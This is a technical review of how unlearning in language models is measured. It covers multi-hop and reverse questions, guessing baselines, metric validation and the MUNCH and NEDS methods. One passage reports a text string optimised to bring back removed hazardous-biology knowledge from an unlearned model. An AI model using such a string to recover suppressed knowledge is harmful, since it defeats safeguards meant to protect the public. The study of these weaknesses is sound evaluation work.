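A model can answer correctly by guessing. Singh and colleagues point out that many TOFU questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model that has forgotten everything can still get half of them right. They wrote their own questions so that each answer is a specific date, name or place.

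Guessing can also inflate probing accuracy, though this is harder to see. In one of Choi and colleagues' runs, NPO without training on retained data damaged the Llama model so badly that its written answers had a ROUGE-L of 0. The model still ranked the right object first for 41% of the multi-hop questions through target facts, and for 38.6% of those about retained facts. A model this damaged is unlikely to be recalling anything, so some right answers must be easy to favour by default, either because there are few plausible candidates or because certain answers are common. A probing accuracy of 40% may therefore be close to what a model would score without remembering any of the facts.

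The relative score does not correct for guessing. Suppose a model answers 85% of a set of four-option questions correctly before unlearning and 25% after, the rate expected from blind guessing. Forget quality comes to 71%, even though the model has no knowledge of the answers left. Subtracting the 25% from both accuracies first gives the correct score of 100%. Where the guessing rate is unknown, testers can measure it by giving the same questions to a model that never learned the facts.

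Guessing also makes the strict rule for paraphrases unreliable unless the answers are very hard to guess. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing the answer to each of 15 paraphrases, and the guesses are independent, it has a 54% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁵) of being right at least once.

Multiple-choice tests can make a model seem to remember more or less than it does. Feng and colleagues put a string of text, optimised to bring back removed knowledge, before each of a set of questions about hazardous biology. The unlearned model scored 53.9% when they took its most probable letter as the answer, but 26.3% when it wrote its own answer. Guessing explains part of the difference, since random letters would score 25%. The string may also have made the model better at picking letters without restoring much knowledge that it could put into words. Pal (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the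 Microscope*, warns that on the same family of questions, low multiple-choice accuracy often overstates how well unlearning has worked, because it ignores what the model writes without options.

### Testing the scores themselves

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) notes that researchers have done little to find out when the usual scores fail. Checking the scores is hard because nobody knows for certain what an unlearned model still contains. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, got around this by training models whose knowledge they controlled. They trained thirty small Llama models on a set of TOFU facts, in formats ranging from biographies to reworded questions, and another thirty on similar material without those facts. A good score should be higher for the models trained on the facts. They measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen model from the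 first group outscores one from the second, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with models that handle images and text. The two sets of results differ on which score is best.

| Score | Text models (Dorna and colleagues) | Image-and-text models (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the reference answer | 0.82 | 0.92 |
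| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Extraction Strength | 0.92 | Not tested |
| Filling in a blank | Not tested | 0.63 |
| Choosing among set answers | Not tested | 0.60 |

Truth Ratio compares the probability of a correct answer with that of similar but false ones. Extraction Strength measures how little of the answer a tester must supply before the model completes the rest word for word. The weak results for fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice questions are consistent with the concern about guessing.

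Both groups also checked whether models scored as having forgotten facts had really lost them. They trained unlearned models and a model that had never seen the facts on those facts, then compared how much each model's scores rose. If the unlearned model recovers much faster, it probably still had some of the knowledge. For ROUGE, Dorna and colleagues got 0.48 on a scale where 1 means no suspicious recovery, which implies that the score of the model new to the facts rose roughly half as much as the unlearned model's. Extraction Strength did better, at 0.68, and ranked first overall. Chen and colleagues got 0.96 for ROUGE-L, which ranked second in their comparison, behind BLEU, another measure of shared wording. A metric that works in one setting may therefore need to be checked again in another.

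These experiments tested averages over whole question sets (400 questions for Dorna and colleagues). A scoring rule can separate models that know the facts from models that don't on average and still misjudge many individual replies. Those errors matter more in a test that follows one fact through a graph. Neither group tested a model judge this way, so the evidence for judges still comes mainly from comparisons with human verdicts.

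## Questions that join several facts, and how many steps to test

To write a multi-hop question, a tester lays triples end to end so that the object of each is the subject of the next. Choi and colleagues write such a chain as

(*s*₁, *r*₁, *o*₁), (*s*₂, *r*₂, *o*₂), …, (*s*ₙ, *r*ₙ, *o*ₙ), where *oᵢ* = *sᵢ*₊₁

The question gives the first subject and all the relations, and the answer is the last object. To answer "Where was Tesla's chief executive born?", the model has to supply the bridge entity, Elon Musk. Adding the fact (Pretoria, country, South Africa) makes a three-hop question with two bridges: "In which country was Tesla's chief executive born?"

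The number of hops is the number of links a question follows in the tester's graph, but a model may answer in fewer steps. A model that has often read that Musk was born in South Africa could answer the three-hop question in two steps, without recalling that he was born in Pretoria.

### Where the forgotten link sits

The usual rule is that the model should fail a question if any triple in its chain is a target for forgetting. A correct answer means different things depending on which triple is the target.

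| Forgotten triple | Question | Right answer | What the answer gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk–Pretoria, the last link | Where was Tesla's chief executive born? | Pretoria | The forgotten object itself |
| Tesla–Musk, the first link | Where was Tesla's chief executive born? | Pretoria | A permitted fact about Musk, without his name |
| Musk–Pretoria, a middle link | In which country was Tesla's chief executive born? | South Africa | Something that fits many birthplaces |

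When the forgotten link comes last, it hardly matters how the model reached the answer. If it answers "Pretoria" when asked where the head of Tesla was born, anyone who knows that Musk runs Tesla learns his birthplace, which the model was supposed to stop revealing. When the forgotten link comes first, the same answer is only indirect evidence that the model still connects Tesla with Musk, because it doesn't name him. A forgotten middle link gives the weakest evidence, because the final answer is often so broad that a model could reach it with a vague or wrong idea of the missing step.

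In Choi and colleagues' questions, the forgotten link can be anywhere in the chain, but most of Shah and colleagues' examples end at the person the model has to forget, as in "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" The two sets of results therefore measure somewhat different things, even when the number of hops is the same.

### MQuAKE as a test of forgetting

Choi and colleagues describe their work as the first on unlearning multi-hop knowledge. They split MQuAKE's original triples, which come with ready-made direct questions, into 1,046 to forget and 9,414 to keep. The forget set also included the 1,036 multi-hop questions with at least one forgotten triple in their chain. These questions average 2.3 hops, so most join only two facts, and nearly all contain a single forgotten triple. Another 1,964 multi-hop questions rely only on retained facts.

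Choi and colleagues put any triple that appeared in more than two multi-hop questions in the set of facts to keep. This makes it easier to separate those facts from the ones to forget. But it also limits what the test can show, because the best-connected facts, which can be reached by the most routes, were never targets for forgetting.

They ran the test with 1%, 5% and 10% of the facts to forget. The NPO results in the opening section come from the 5% run, which had 523 targets. The table gives the probing accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at all three sizes, after NPO with added training on retained data.

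| Facts to forget | Targets, asked directly | Multi-hop, through a target | Multi-hop, retained facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | 70.5 | 92.3 | 96.7 |
| 523 | 66.8 | 90.0 | 95.4 |
| 1,046 | 67.3 | 79.6 | 84.1 |

Before unlearning, these scores were all between 98 and 99.2. When the list of targets is longer, accuracy on multi-hop questions (third column) falls much further, but accuracy on the retained questions falls almost as steeply. Choi and colleagues warn that what looks like more effective unlearning may just be catastrophic forgetting, a general loss of knowledge that has little to do with the targets.

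With 104 target facts, accuracy fell by 6.7 points on multi-hop questions that pass through a target and by 1.6 points on retained ones, a difference of 5.1 points. The difference was 5.2 points with 523 targets and 4.3 with 1,046. The part of the fall specific to the forgotten facts therefore stayed at about 5 points, and the rest was collateral forgetting. For direct questions in the 523-target run, the same difference was 28 points, more than five times as large as for multi-hop questions.

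Some of those surviving answers may not come from the target fact. One of Choi and colleagues' questions asks for the continent of the country that the sports team Castres Olympique comes from. The original model wrongly placed the team in the United Kingdom, then correctly answered "Europe". After gradient ascent with added training on retained data, the model wrote that the team comes from France and that the answer is Europe. Both steps in the second reply are right, so the model had retained whichever fact was targeted. Scoring only the final answer counts the two replies as equal evidence of knowledge.

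### Splitting the question to catch the fact

Choi and colleagues propose a remedy, MUNCH, which adds a checking procedure around the unlearned model without changing its weights. It relies on the fact that unlearning works better on direct questions.

1. GPT-4o splits the multi-hop question into direct ones, such as "Who is the head of government of the City of Sydney?" and "What is the occupation of that person?"
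2. The original model, from before unlearning, answers them in order.
3. The unlearned model scores each of these answers by how improbable it finds them.
4. If any score is above a threshold, the system replies with something like "I don't know". Otherwise it gives the last answer.

The score in step 3 is

uncertainty = −log Pr(answer | direct question)

with the probability taken from the unlearned model. Unlearning has pushed down the probability of the target answers, so a high score suggests that the chain contains a forgotten fact. Choi and colleagues set the threshold where it best separates the scores of forgotten facts from those of a sample of retained ones. To save computation, the system also compares each direct question with a stored list of the forgotten facts, and skips the calculation when it finds a close match.

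For the Llama model with 523 targets, MUNCH reduced probing accuracy on the multi-hop questions through a target from 90.0% to 7.4%, but it also reduced accuracy on the retained questions from 95.4% to 86.2%. Retained accuracy fell further at the other two sizes, from 96.7% to 75.1% with 104 targets and from 84.1% to 67.3% with 1,046.

This method filters the output, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the knowledge stays in the weights, where a skilled attacker might still extract it. The operator also has to keep the original model, with every fact intact, and a list of what it promised to forget. Someone who has asked a company to delete her data may not be happy with that. The result is still useful as a diagnosis. Part of the effect may come from the stored list, but the rest depends on the unlearned model giving the target answers low probability when asked about one link at a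 time, even though it answered a longer question containing the same links.

### Leftovers at one, two and three hops

Shah and colleagues varied the length of the question. They used twelve methods to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct forget celebrities from RWKU. Nine of these use gradient ascent, DPO or NPO, either alone, with added training on retained data, or with a penalty for changing answers on retained data. The other three are task vectors, an instruction in the prompt, and unlearning via logit difference (ULD), which trains an assistant model on the material to be forgotten and subtracts its output scores from those of the main model. They sampled 100 questions of each kind at random.

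The table shows the average accuracy over the twelve methods, with forget quality calculated by the formula from the previous section.

| Question | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hop | 98.6 | 20.1 | 80% |
| Two hops | 97.2 | 27.0 | 72% |
| Three hops | 84.1 | 33.9 | 60% |

After unlearning, the models kept 20% of their original accuracy on one-hop questions, 28% on two-hop questions and 40% on three-hop questions. The raw scores understate this trend because the model was already worse at three-hop questions before unlearning. The trend holds for all twelve methods. ULD left the least accuracy, with raw scores of 11.2%, 18.7% and 28.1% for one, two and three hops, and task vectors left the most, with 28.3%, 44.5% and 54.1%.

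The averages look similar for other models. By the same calculation, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini kept 25%, 33% and 48% of its accuracy, and IBM's Granite 3.2 8B kept 20%, 28% and 41%. For the invented authors in TOFU, Llama kept 22%, 31% and 43%.

This pattern is regular, but it is based on few people. Unlearning many celebrities at once tends to ruin a model, so each run unlearned only two of RWKU's 200 people (1%). With three runs, each average covers at most six celebrities. The twelve methods also don't confirm the pattern independently, since most are closely related and all were tested on the same people. The pattern was less consistent in Qian and colleagues' experiments, which used different methods and questions. Chains exposed more leftover knowledge than direct questions in only 10 of their 18 pairings of method and model.

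The three-hop questions may also differ from the shorter ones in ways other than length. One of Shah and colleagues' examples is "Who is married to the author of the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" The answer is Tabitha King. Stephen King is only an intermediate step, so the model can answer correctly without producing the name that unlearning has suppressed. If many three-hop questions are like this, they could be easier for an unlearned model regardless of their length. A cleaner comparison would always ask for the same person and change only the description. Shah and colleagues' main illustration does this with three descriptions of Stephen King: the author of *The Shining*, the author of the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance, and the author of the book whose protagonist is the winter caretaker of the Overlook Hotel.

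Replacing the bridge entities in the two-hop questions with other names for the same things raised average accuracy across methods from 27.0% to 29.4%, while the untouched model's score barely moved (97.2% to 97.4%). The score rose for every method. A second variation, which gave the model worked examples and had it solve the question step by step, made no difference on average. Six methods scored slightly higher and six slightly lower, none by more than 1.4 points.

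### Spared layers as an explanation

Shah and colleagues try to explain why an unlearned model would fail a simple question but answer a harder one by studying the order in which the model works things out. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and each layer adds to an internal representation of every word. Researchers can read these representations with a technique called Patchscopes. They copy the representation of a chosen word at a chosen layer, insert it into an unrelated prompt such as "cat is cat, table is table, X is", and let the model continue. If the model writes "Stephen King", the representation already contained the author at that point.

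The method comes from earlier work on unaltered models. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied six models with two-hop prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge (John Lennon) first became readable at about layer 9 on average, at the end of the phrase describing him. The answer (Yoko Ono) first appeared at about layer 13 or 14, at the last word of the prompt. When the model knew both facts but answered the joined question incorrectly, the bridge and the answer appeared later, at about layers 12 and 17.

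Biran and colleagues concluded that the model looks up the two facts in sequence, and that it may reach the second lookup too late, in layers that no longer hold the necessary knowledge. To test this, they copied a representation from a later layer into an earlier one and let the model continue from there. This repaired 32% to 66% of the failures across the six models. They counted a failure as repaired if any pair of layers worked, so the results show that the knowledge was available but don't provide a practical way to use it.

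Shah and colleagues applied the technique to their running example. For the direct question about *The Shining*, "Stephen King" became readable in the middle layers. For the question about Jack Torrance, the book appeared in layers 1 to 11 and King only in layers 12 to 32. After unlearning, the direct lookup had almost disappeared, but the two-stage lookup still worked. Their explanation is that unlearning mostly disrupts the middle layers, where the model retrieves answers to direct questions, and spares the later layers, where it finishes answering two-hop questions.

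This hypothesis is reasonable but has little support. Shah and colleagues centre their analysis on one example, which they picked because the direct question failed and the two-hop one succeeded. They call the result qualitative and leave measurement to others. The range from layer 12 to layer 32 also covers much of the middle of the network. A stronger test would be to disable the later layers in an unlearned model and check whether the two-hop answers disappear.

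Two of their own results fit the hypothesis badly. First, accuracy rose with length, from 14.7% to 19.2% to 28.5%, even when the method was an instruction in the prompt, which changes no weights and so cannot damage the middle layers. The model may fail to connect a question about Jack Torrance to King. Second, in the step-by-step variation, once the model has written down "The Shining", it only has to name the author, which is the kind of direct question that unlearning had mostly blocked. Accuracy should have fallen from 27% toward the one-hop figure of 20%, but it did not move. Perhaps the models wrote out the steps without relying on them.

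Later work also makes it doubtful that the account extends beyond two hops. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, ran a similar analysis on MQuAKE questions with up to four hops. At two hops they found the expected order, with the bridge before the answer. At four hops in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before even the first bridge (layer 5.6). They propose that the early layers recall many loosely related facts at once and later layers select among them. Shah and colleagues found the most leftover knowledge at three hops, where it starts to become doubtful that the model looks up facts strictly in sequence.

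### Memorised answers and failed joins

A multi-hop score is easy to interpret only if the model answers by joining the facts. Researchers call this latent or silent reasoning when the model does it without writing out the steps. A model may instead have memorised the final answer, which raises its score, so a right answer is only weak evidence that it still knows the link it was meant to forget. The score can also be too low, because a model may still have every fact but be unable to join them.

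Memorised answers, known as shortcuts, are common. If enough texts mention "Imagine" and Yoko Ono together, a model can link the two directly without first identifying John Lennon. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that accuracy drops by nearly a factor of three once researchers remove questions that allow such shortcuts. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after losing the knowledge needed for the first hop.

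Biran and colleagues screened for shortcuts with two extra prompts per question. One left out the starting point ("The spouse of the performer is") and the other left out the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). They discarded the question if the model answered "Yoko Ono" to either. Depending on the model, this removed 10% to 14% of their 82,020 questions. Shortcuts probably make up a larger share of the correct answers, because the total includes many questions that the models could not answer. The check takes little compute, and a test of forgetting could use it unchanged. For the Tesla question, testers would ask where "the chief executive" was born and where "Tesla" was born, and drop the question if the model answered "Pretoria" to either.

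Models also often fail to combine facts that they can recall one at a time. Liu and colleagues counted how often each of two models answered a multi-hop question correctly when it had answered every link correctly as a separate question. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Hops | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 59% |
| 3 | 27% | 41% |
| 4 | 19% | 41% |

Llama 3 therefore failed about two in five two-hop questions despite knowing both facts. If each join succeeded 59% of the time, independently of the others, Llama 3 would answer 35% of three-hop questions and 21% of four-hop questions correctly. But it got 41% at four hops, as the last row of the table shows, which suggests that it reached many of those answers without following the whole chain. The comparison is rough because the questions at each length concern different things.

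For some time, evidence was mixed on whether models can join facts silently. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used prompts like "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They tested whether mentioning the song activated the model's internal representation of Stevie Wonder, and whether strengthening that representation helped the model use stored information about his mother. For some types of relation, they found signs of both steps in over 80% of prompts. On average, though, the evidence was strong only for the first step, and larger models improved on that step but not on the second.

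The safest way to rule out shortcuts is to use facts that the model cannot have seen together. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports on models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, trained on invented facts. Without writing out their reasoning, the models could join an invented fact to a real one but failed to join two invented facts. A question that joins only invented facts may therefore make unlearning look successful when the model could never have answered it, unless the tester checks before unlearning that it could.

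Newer models are better at this. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports tests on questions that probably nobody had written down before, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. The models had to answer immediately. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop ones right, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. Both models have since had successors. A three-hop question needs two joins, so if each join succeeded independently at the two-hop rate, the three-hop scores would be 36% (0.60²) and about 10% (0.31²). The actual scores are close to these, unlike Llama's on MQuAKE, as one would expect if shortcuts played little part.

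Shortcuts may help explain the rising scores that Shah and colleagues found, because their known-fact filter removes most of the failed joins but keeps the shortcuts. Suppose, for illustration, that a model uses a shortcut to answer 10% of questions at any length, and that it answers another 60% of two-hop questions and 40% of three-hop questions by joining facts. After filtering, shortcuts account for 10 out of 70 two-hop questions (14%) and 10 out of 50 three-hop questions (20%). If unlearning then destroys every target fact but leaves the shortcuts intact, the model will still score 14% at two hops and 20% at three, so the score rises with length even though no target fact has survived.

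It is unknown how much of the real trend comes from shortcuts. They cannot explain all of it if they are rarer for long chains than for short ones, which seems likely for obscure facts but less so for a celebrity like Stephen King. A shortcut can also do harm. If the chain ends at the forgotten fact, a memorised connection between Jack Torrance and Stephen King still reveals the author, and a person who wants to be forgotten will not care which route the model took. Whether the model used a shortcut matters more when the forgotten link is earlier in the chain. It also matters more to anyone trying to improve an unlearning method, because leaks through a shortcut and leaks through the full chain need different fixes.

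### Why tests stop at three hops

Shah and colleagues say they stopped at three hops to limit the computation and keep the test practical for others to run. A strict known-fact filter would also leave few longer questions to test. Of the four-hop questions in Liu and colleagues' data, GPT-J answered only 42 correctly along with all of their links, and Llama 3 answered 275. MQuAKE contains four-hop questions, but they can have little influence on Choi and colleagues' results because the forget set averages 2.3 hops.

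Long chains also tend to end in answers that are easy to guess. One four-hop example in the instructions for MUNCH asks for the capital of the country where the chief executive of the company behind the game *Fortnite* was born. The chain goes from the game to Epic Games, Tim Sweeney, the United States and Washington. A model that has no information about Sweeney could still answer correctly by guessing that the head of a games company is American.

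So nobody knows what happens to leftover knowledge with more hops. The rise from 20% to 28% to 40% of original accuracy might continue, level off or reverse. Each extra hop should lower the score by adding a link that collateral forgetting can break and a join that can fail. But it also makes the question less like those used in unlearning, and perhaps makes the answer broader, which should raise the score. Every model will fail beyond some number of hops, whether or not it has forgotten anything, and longer questions are then useless as a test. That limit varies between models. Claude Opus 4 failed most of the silent three-hop questions in the LessWrong post, whereas Gemini 3 Pro answered a third of them. Results from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, such as those that Choi and Shah and their colleagues used, are therefore a poor guide to how many hops to test in a stronger one.

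Choi and colleagues also ask how many hops a model *should* forget, and leave the question open. Facts connect to other facts without a natural boundary, and they fear that trying to remove all the multi-hop knowledge that depends on a target fact could have catastrophic effects on the rest of the model's knowledge. The case for requiring a model to fail these questions also gets weaker as the number of hops grows. If Musk's birthplace is the fact to be forgotten, a model that names Pretoria when asked where Tesla's chief executive was born has plainly leaked it. A model that names only the continent has revealed much less, but the strict rule treats the two answers alike.

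The limit of three hops is harder to defend for models that reason at length in writing before they answer. Such a model can write down the first bridge, recall the next fact and continue, rather than joining the facts silently, so it may be able to follow chains of five or six hops. This could help or hinder unlearning. Writing out the steps turns the forgotten link back into a direct question, and unlearning works best on direct questions. But the model can also try another approach when one fails, or list what it remembers about a person and work out the missing fact from that.

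Shah and colleagues' step-by-step variation comes closest to testing this, but it cannot settle the matter. The untouched model already answered 97.2% of the selected two-hop questions without help, so writing out steps could barely improve its accuracy before unlearning. The filter would have removed any question that the model could answer only by writing out its steps. A fair test for such models would apply the filter with reasoning switched on and then use longer chains.

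The test would also have to score both the reasoning and the answer. In the Castres Olympique example, the unlearned model wrote "France" before answering "Europe". A model could write the supposedly forgotten name in its reasoning and then answer "I don't know". A tester who read only the answer would count the fact as forgotten.

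## Reverse questions and other logical forms

Chain questions follow the links of a graph forward, from subject to object. A reverse question follows a single link backward, giving the object of the target fact and asking for its subject. If the target fact is (France, capital, Paris), the direct question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reverse question is "Which country has Paris as its capital?" Both questions test the same triple, so a model that has forgotten it should fail both.

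For privacy, reverse questions can matter as much as direct ones. Someone who wants a model to forget her phone number does not want it to reveal the number when given her name, or her name when given the number.

### When a reverse question has one answer

A reverse question is easy to score only if the object is linked to a single subject, which depends on the relation.

| Target fact | Reverse question | Right answers |
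|---|---|---|
| (France, capital, Paris) | Which country has Paris as its capital? | France |
| (Tesla, chief executive, Elon Musk) | Which company does Elon Musk run? | Tesla or SpaceX |
| (Elon Musk, place of birth, Pretoria) | Who was born in Pretoria? | A very large number of people |

A model that has forgotten the Tesla fact can truthfully answer "SpaceX", but so can a model that remembers both companies. If the tester accepts only "Tesla", both models are counted as having forgotten. Ambiguous reverse questions therefore make forgetting look more complete than it is. The tester can't always identify these questions from the graph, because it may be missing triples. For example, the small graph from the opening section contains only one person born in Pretoria.

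Testers can add details to a reverse question until only one answer fits, but those details may give the answer away. In *How Well Do LLMs Unlearn Facts?*, Dahal and Xiong suggest the question "Which physicist who developed relativity won a Nobel Prize?" for the target fact (Einstein, won, Nobel Prize). A model that had forgotten the prize could still answer "Einstein" from the relativity clue. Testers can catch this by leaving out the target relation, much as Biran and colleagues screened for shortcuts. If the model names Einstein when asked only which physicist developed relativity, the longer question cannot show whether it remembers the prize.

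The same concern applies when a model is meant to forget everything about a person. *RWKU* (2024), the benchmark about celebrities, includes reverse questions that describe the person and ask for the name. Any detail in the description can lead to the name, so a right answer shows that the model can still identify the person, but not which fact it used.

### The reversal curse

Ambiguity is the smaller problem. Many models could not have answered the reverse question even before unlearning.

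In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on facts about invented celebrities. Some sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first. Each type had 30 facts, each written in 30 wordings. When a question followed the same order as the training sentences, the largest model gave the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50.0% of the time (descriptions are harder to match exactly). When the question reversed the order, the model scored 0.1% and 0.0%. It also assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random one.

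Larger models, more data and adding other facts in both orders did not help models reverse facts they had learned in only one order. The models could reverse a fact that appeared in their prompt, so they can see that "A is B" implies "B is A". The failure therefore comes from how they learn facts in training.

An ordinary language model learns to predict each word from the words before it. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains, a sentence of the form "A is B" therefore trains the model to produce B after A, but does not directly train it to produce A after B. In probability theory the two directions are tied together by Bayes' rule:

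Pr(A | B) = Pr(B | A) × Pr(A) / Pr(B)

However, a language model may not follow this rule, because it calculates each direction separately. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for a simplified model that training on forward facts alone does not make the right reverse answer any more likely than the wrong ones.

With real people the effect is weaker but still large. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It succeeded 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name. GPT-4 may have failed to give some answers because OpenAI had trained it to protect privacy,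 but Llama models without such training showed the same gap.

Given these numbers, a tester who kept every fact for which GPT-4 answers the direct question, and then scored the reverse questions, would count two-thirds of the facts as forgotten before any unlearning had taken place. The known-fact filter therefore has to check that the model can answer the reverse question before unlearning.

The filter will probably remove more questions about obscure people than about famous ones. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of words of training text, because most facts appear rarely. A celebrity's birthplace appears in many sentences, sometimes before the name and sometimes after it, while a private person's may appear only once. A model may therefore never have been able to answer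 reverse questions about the people whose information is most likely to need unlearning, which would leave no reverse recall to test.

How a model learns also affects how well it handles reversed questions. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), Llama scored 0% on a reversal task, while GLM, which learns by filling in gaps in text, reached about 80%.

### A failed reverse question can hide a fact

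Newer models do much better at reverse questions, and when they fail, they often still have the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model had stored each fact by giving it the original passage up to the answer. They then asked about the stored facts without the passage. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of them when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. (Its predecessor's 33% came from a different set of questions, so the two results do not measure progress precisely.)

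When the models could choose from a list, reverse questions were no longer harder than direct ones. They were easier for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Reasoning before answering also helped, narrowing GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2. Calderon and colleagues conclude that these models have learned the association in both directions but have trouble retrieving it in reverse.

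Their result seems to conflict with that of Berglund and colleagues, whose models showed no preference for the right name. The results probably differ because Berglund and colleagues made sure that each test fact appeared in the training text in only one order, while a fact from Wikipedia may appear in the opposite order on another page.

Failing an open reverse question is therefore weak evidence that a model has forgotten a fact, even if the model answered the question correctly before unlearning. Unlearning may have made the name harder to retrieve without removing the association. A tester can check for this by offering the name among plausible alternatives and by letting the model reason before it answers. The known-fact filter can also hide remaining associations, because it drops names that the model could have recognised in a list but not produced unaided.

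### Why unlearning may leave the reverse direction alone

If a model that learns a fact in one direction does not learn it in the other, unlearning it in one direction may not remove it in the other. Most methods train on direct questions, which lowers the probability of the object given the subject. The reverse question depends on the probability of the subject given the object, which this training does not target.

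Berglund and colleagues point to earlier work on knowledge editing in which changing a fact in one direction did not change it in the other. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) describes a more general version of this problem, in which training a model to forget one form of a fact leaves equivalent forms largely intact.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to restore hidden words, which let them overcome the reversal curse, and examined their internals. On facts about invented celebrities, BERT-Large, an older model that reads the text on both sides of a gap, scored 86.4% on reverse questions, and Google's Gemma 3 4B scored 45.0%. Both scored 0% when the training never hid the subject, so the models had to practise predicting the subject before they could answer in reverse.

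Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse. The representations were far apart, and a simple classifier could not reliably distinguish pairs made up of a fact and its reverse from certain other pairs of facts. They conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries. If so, an unlearning method could erase one entry and leave the other intact, but they did not test unlearning. Their classifier could also detect only linear patterns, so a nonlinear link between the two entries remains possible.

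### Reverse questions in GONE

*GONE* tests this with real facts. For each target fact from Wikidata, it uses DeepSeek-V3 to write one direct question, two paraphrases, one reverse question, two two-hop questions and one three-hop question, and then applies the known-fact filter. The unlearning methods train only on the direct questions, so the other questions test whether forgetting extends beyond the wording used in training.

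The filter left 180 direct questions but only 110 reverse ones, so at least 70 of the facts that the model could recall directly had no usable reverse question. The reverse results exclude facts from ConceptNet, the database of everyday associations, because their reverse questions have too many possible answers. For example, many different things are used for cutting.

*GONE* measures forgetting as

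unlearning efficacy = 1 − ROUGE-L recall

so 1 means that none of the reference answer's wording appears in the reply. After NPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.635 on direct questions but only 0.209 on reverse questions. Its replies to the reverse questions therefore still contained 79% of the reference wording on average.

The results for Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral, show why the starting point matters. Gradient ascent scored 0.985 on direct questions and 0.322 on reverse ones, but the untouched model had already scored 0.364 on the reverse questions. It scored that high even though the filter should have left only questions it could answer, because the filter used a different prompt, which let the model think briefly, and because ROUGE-L penalises correct answers that are worded differently. Recall is one minus the score, so reverse recall rose slightly,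 from 0.636 before unlearning to 0.678 after it.

The table gives relative scores for five of the eight methods, calculated from the published results. Each score is the share of its original recall that Mistral lost under that method.

| Method | Direct | Reverse | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 98% | −7% | 47% |
| NPO | 99% | 58% | 100% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 97% | 26% | 92% |
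| AlphaEdit, a knowledge-editing method | 77% | 10% | 63% |
| NEDS | 100% | 31% | 100% |

Mistral lost less on reverse questions than on direct ones with seven of the eight methods. The exception was a variant called gradient descent, which caused little loss on either.

The −7%, which is a rise in reverse recall, may hide a small loss. Gradient ascent also raised Mistral's recall of retained facts from 0.653 to 0.834, which suggests the extra training brought its replies closer to the expected wording. If reverse recall had risen in the same proportion, it would have reached 0.81, and the actual 0.678 would mean a loss of about 17%. When *GONE* used fill-in-the-blank sentences instead of questions, gradient ascent cut reverse recall by 13%. Both figures are far smaller than the 98% loss on direct questions.

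NPO's 58% shows that forgetting can spread to the reverse direction. How far it spreads depends on the model, since the same method left most of Llama's reverse recall intact.

But some of this reverse recall may not involve the target fact. *GONE* points out that asking which country has a given capital has a unique answer, but capitals are only one of its seven Wikidata relations. The others include the director of a film, the headquarters of an organisation and a person's citizenship, where many subjects usually share the same object. To make the answer unique, DeepSeek's instructions let it describe the subject. A question might then ask which German-born physicist who developed relativity was a Swiss citizen. A model that had forgotten Einstein's citizenship could still easily answer from the description. Such clues could explain part of the difference between direct and reverse results.

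### A method that protects the neighbours

*GONE* also introduces an unlearning method, neighbourhood-expanded distribution shaping (NEDS). It uses the usual two-term loss, with NPO as the forgetting loss and ten facts related to the target as the retained data. These facts are meant to act as anchors, keeping the model's other answers about related facts unchanged while training makes the target answer less likely.

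On Mistral, NEDS scored a perfect 1.000 on direct questions and kept more of the retained facts than NPO did (0.839 against 0.717). On reverse questions it scored lower than NPO (0.562 against 0.730) and came fourth of the eight methods. It also scored lower than NPO when fill-in-the-blank prompts replaced the questions (0.527 against 0.676). The anchors may be part of the reason, because training that protects facts close to the target could also protect the reverse form of the target fact.

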